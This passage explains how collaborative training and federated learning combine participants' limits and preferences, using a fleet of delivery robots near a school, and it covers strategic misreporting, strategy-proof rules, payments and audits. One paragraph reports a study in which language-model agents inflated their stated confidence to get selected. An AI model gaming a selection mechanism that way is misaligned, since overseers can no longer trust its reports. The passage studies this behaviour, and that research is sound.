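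A relaxation need not weaken limits that can all be met at once. *Constraint Coupled Distributed Optimization* (2017) lets agents exceed a shared limit by a common amount, but adds that amount, multiplied by a large factor M, to the total loss. In the original fleet of nine fast robots and one school robot, any M above 7.2 would reduce the violation to zero.

Spreading the violation can lead agents that did not cause the conflict to break their own limits. In a simulation in *Collaborative Satisfaction of Long-Term Spatial Constraints in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), three agents had to keep certain distances, and the researchers tightened one agent's limits until the three sets of limits were incompatible. The agents settled on an arrangement that kept the overall violation as small as possible, but none of them fully met its limits. The two agents whose limits had not changed broke them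 slightly, which reduced the violation for the group.

Ranking the limits avoids this. If the school's limit comes first, the fleet drives at 0.2 and the hospital gets the fastest speed that limit allows, which is also 0.2. The last option is to give the two robots separate models, but as the previous section explained, this works only if each site's limit concerns its own robot's driving.

### What a participant gains by exaggerating

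These rules all assume that participants state their limits honestly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people who rate a model's answers become strategic once they understand how the system combines their ratings.

Under a plain mean, the tenth operator gains almost nothing by lying. It would have to report −7 to bring the fleet's speed down to 0.2, but the lowest it can report is 0, which lowers the speed only from 0.92 to 0.9.

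A median rule is strategy-proof under certain conditions, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) cite this result, which is Moulin's, in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For a single number, the condition is that each participant has one best value and likes other values less the further they are from it on either side. A participant whose best value is below the median can move the median only by reporting a value above it, which makes the outcome worse for that participant. But the median also leaves the school robot with no influence, as an earlier section showed.

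Taking the lowest report is strategy-proof for a similar reason, and it protects the school. The tenth operator reports 0.2 and gets 0.2, and the other operators could change the speed only by lowering it further below the value they prefer. However, an operator whose robot is safe at 0.2 may prefer 0.1 to save battery, and can get it by reporting 0.1. A strategy-proof rule gives operators no reason to misreport what they want, but it doesn't distinguish a preference from a safety requirement.

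The same false claim of 0.1 lowers the speed from 0.92 to 0.91 when the robots average finished models, and from 0.2 to 0.1 under projection or an uncapped multiplier. The methods that best protect a real limit therefore also let a false one change the speed the most.

Overstating a loss works in much the same way. With averaged gradients, an operator whose loss has a curvature of 9 gets a speed of 0.5, but can lower it to 0.2 by sending four times the true gradient. A rule that favours the client with the largest loss can be manipulated by the same exaggeration.

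A participant can do this without a hostile motive. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) studies clients who care only about their own accuracy. In one example, four clients want different values of a single parameter, and honest training settles at 1.25. The first client, whose best value is 0, triples its gradient and moves the result to about 0.94. Its loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third client's rises from 3.69 to 5.39. In a related example where many clients estimate averages and all can exaggerate, the final estimate becomes less accurate for everyone.

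### Rules that make honesty pay

One remedy is to charge participants for the effect of their reports. Park and colleagues start with a case in which the minimum rule fails. One rater gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and every other rater gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The rule takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales the two so that they add up to one, which gives 1/3 and 2/3. If the first rater instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the result is exactly 0.6 and 0.4, however many others there are. (The rule that takes the lowest speed is immune to this because it involves no rescaling.)

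Their solution chooses the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, and charges each rater for the harm the report does to others:

charge = (others' total distance from the chosen result) − (others' smallest possible total distance)

They prove that honesty is then each rater's best strategy whatever the others do, and that the result is best for the group as a whole. But the rule requires participants to make payments. Suppose the robots' operators use it with their losses in place of distances, and the school robot's loss has a curvature of 91. The fleet drives at 0.09, and the school robot's operator pays 3.73 for slowing the others down, while each of the other nine pays about 0.004. The school robot's operator is still better off, since its loss at a speed of 1 would be 45.5. But the rule counts slower driving past the school as a harm to the other nine, and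 it charges the school robot's operator as much as it would charge someone who merely dislikes speed and submits the same report.

Payments are impractical in many settings, so Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a rule without them. They show that one strategic rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about something nobody cares about. They also prove that, with k raters, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategy-proof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The median and the minimum avoid this limit in the robots' case only because the operators choose a single number and each operator has one best value.

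Their own method settles for making lies unprofitable beyond a small amount. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy with the best worst case. The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

κ · √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the possible policies. Halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons. The proof also assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others.

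The median itself is the larger problem for a minority. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best total as raters and comparisons increase, but the proof relies on the median being close to the mean in a large group. If a tenth of the raters object very strongly to a feature that the rest mildly like, the median stays far from the mean, however large the group.

Competition gives participants another reason to mislead. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) models firms that benefit when their own estimates are good and when their rivals' estimates are bad. Under plain averaging, no stable outcome keeps every firm's manipulation finite, because as long as a firm uses the average at all, its rivals gain by adding more noise to it.

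One proposal charges each firm C times the squared distance between its report and the average report, and divides the money equally among the other firms. Honesty is then stable if C is greater than 1/((N − 1)² − 1) for N firms, or 1/80 for ten. If everyone is honest, each firm's expected net payment is zero, but only because the analysis assumes that all the firms' data are drawn in the same way. By the same formula, with ten participants, an honest school operator who reports 0.2 while the others report 1 pays a net 0.51C. In an experiment with handwriting data, 90% of honest participants paid very little, but an unusual participant would probably be among the other 10%.

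Dorner and colleagues also offer a version without money, in which the server sends a noisier result to anyone whose report is far from the average. The school robot would get a less reliable model as a penalty for being cautious. The researchers found a gap in the original theorem for this version when they used a language model to help formalise their results in the proof-checking language Lean. A firm could ignore the server's result completely and then add unlimited noise without harming itself. The corrected theorem therefore requires every firm to rely on the shared result to some extent.

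Chakarov and colleagues charge each client C times the amount by which its squared gradient exceeds the others' average, and pay the client if its gradient is smaller. Under assumptions that include bowl-shaped losses, they prove that honesty is close to each client's best strategy when the others are honest. In tests with images, tweets and Shakespeare's plays, a large enough charge removed the incentive to exaggerate. But the maximum payment grows with the differences between clients. At a speed of 0.09, the honest school robot's gradient is 8.19 and the others' are 0.91, so its operator would owe about 66C in every round for the steepness that had kept the fleet within the limit.

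### Agreements, audits and the right to leave

Participants can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on limits before training. They can check whether any model could meet all the limits, and decide in advance which ones to relax if none can. Discussion may also show that a limit is broader than necessary. If the school operator needs 0.2 only within 100 metres of the school, and the hospital robot never goes there, a model that takes the robot's location into account can satisfy both. However, everyone has to disclose their limits, and nobody can foresee every danger. The agreement therefore needs a way to add limits later, with a higher standard of evidence so that participants can't invent one whenever training produces a result they dislike.

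An audit can supply that evidence. An inspector could measure the robot's stopping distance and count the children who cross the road. Unlike the payments above, an audit penalises false claims but not honest outliers. Even if it catches only one lie in five, and cancels the false limit when it does, a fine of more than four times the gain makes lying unprofitable on average.

Some checks are too weak to work alone, though. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested language-model agents that reported how confident they were in their answers. When the system selected agents by confidence, they raised their reports by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring the reports for accuracy reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that could get selected by exaggerating still exaggerated enough to be selected. Values are harder to audit than facts, because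 an inspector can't measure whether a hospital is right to want a model to refuse a certain request. The inspector can still check whether the hospital applies the same rule to its other software.

A participant can also leave. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (2022) uses this option to define a fair model as one where no group could do much better by training its own. How much better counts depends on the group's size. Chaudhury and colleagues explain that this guarantees a lone agent among n at least 1/n of the benefit it would get from its ideal model. One robot in ten would be guaranteed a tenth, which could still be far from meeting its limit. They also show that even this guarantee can be impossible with the kinds of losses neural networks have. In their example, two agents benefit only from models at opposite ends of the range, so every shared model is worthless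 to at least one of them.

The more a participant contributes, the stronger its threat to leave. A school robot's operator could bargain for a lower speed if it held half of the fleet's delivery records, but not if it held a thousandth of them. A large participant could use the same threat to make the others drop their limits. Leaving also doesn't protect the children at the school unless the remaining operators have agreed to keep the limit.
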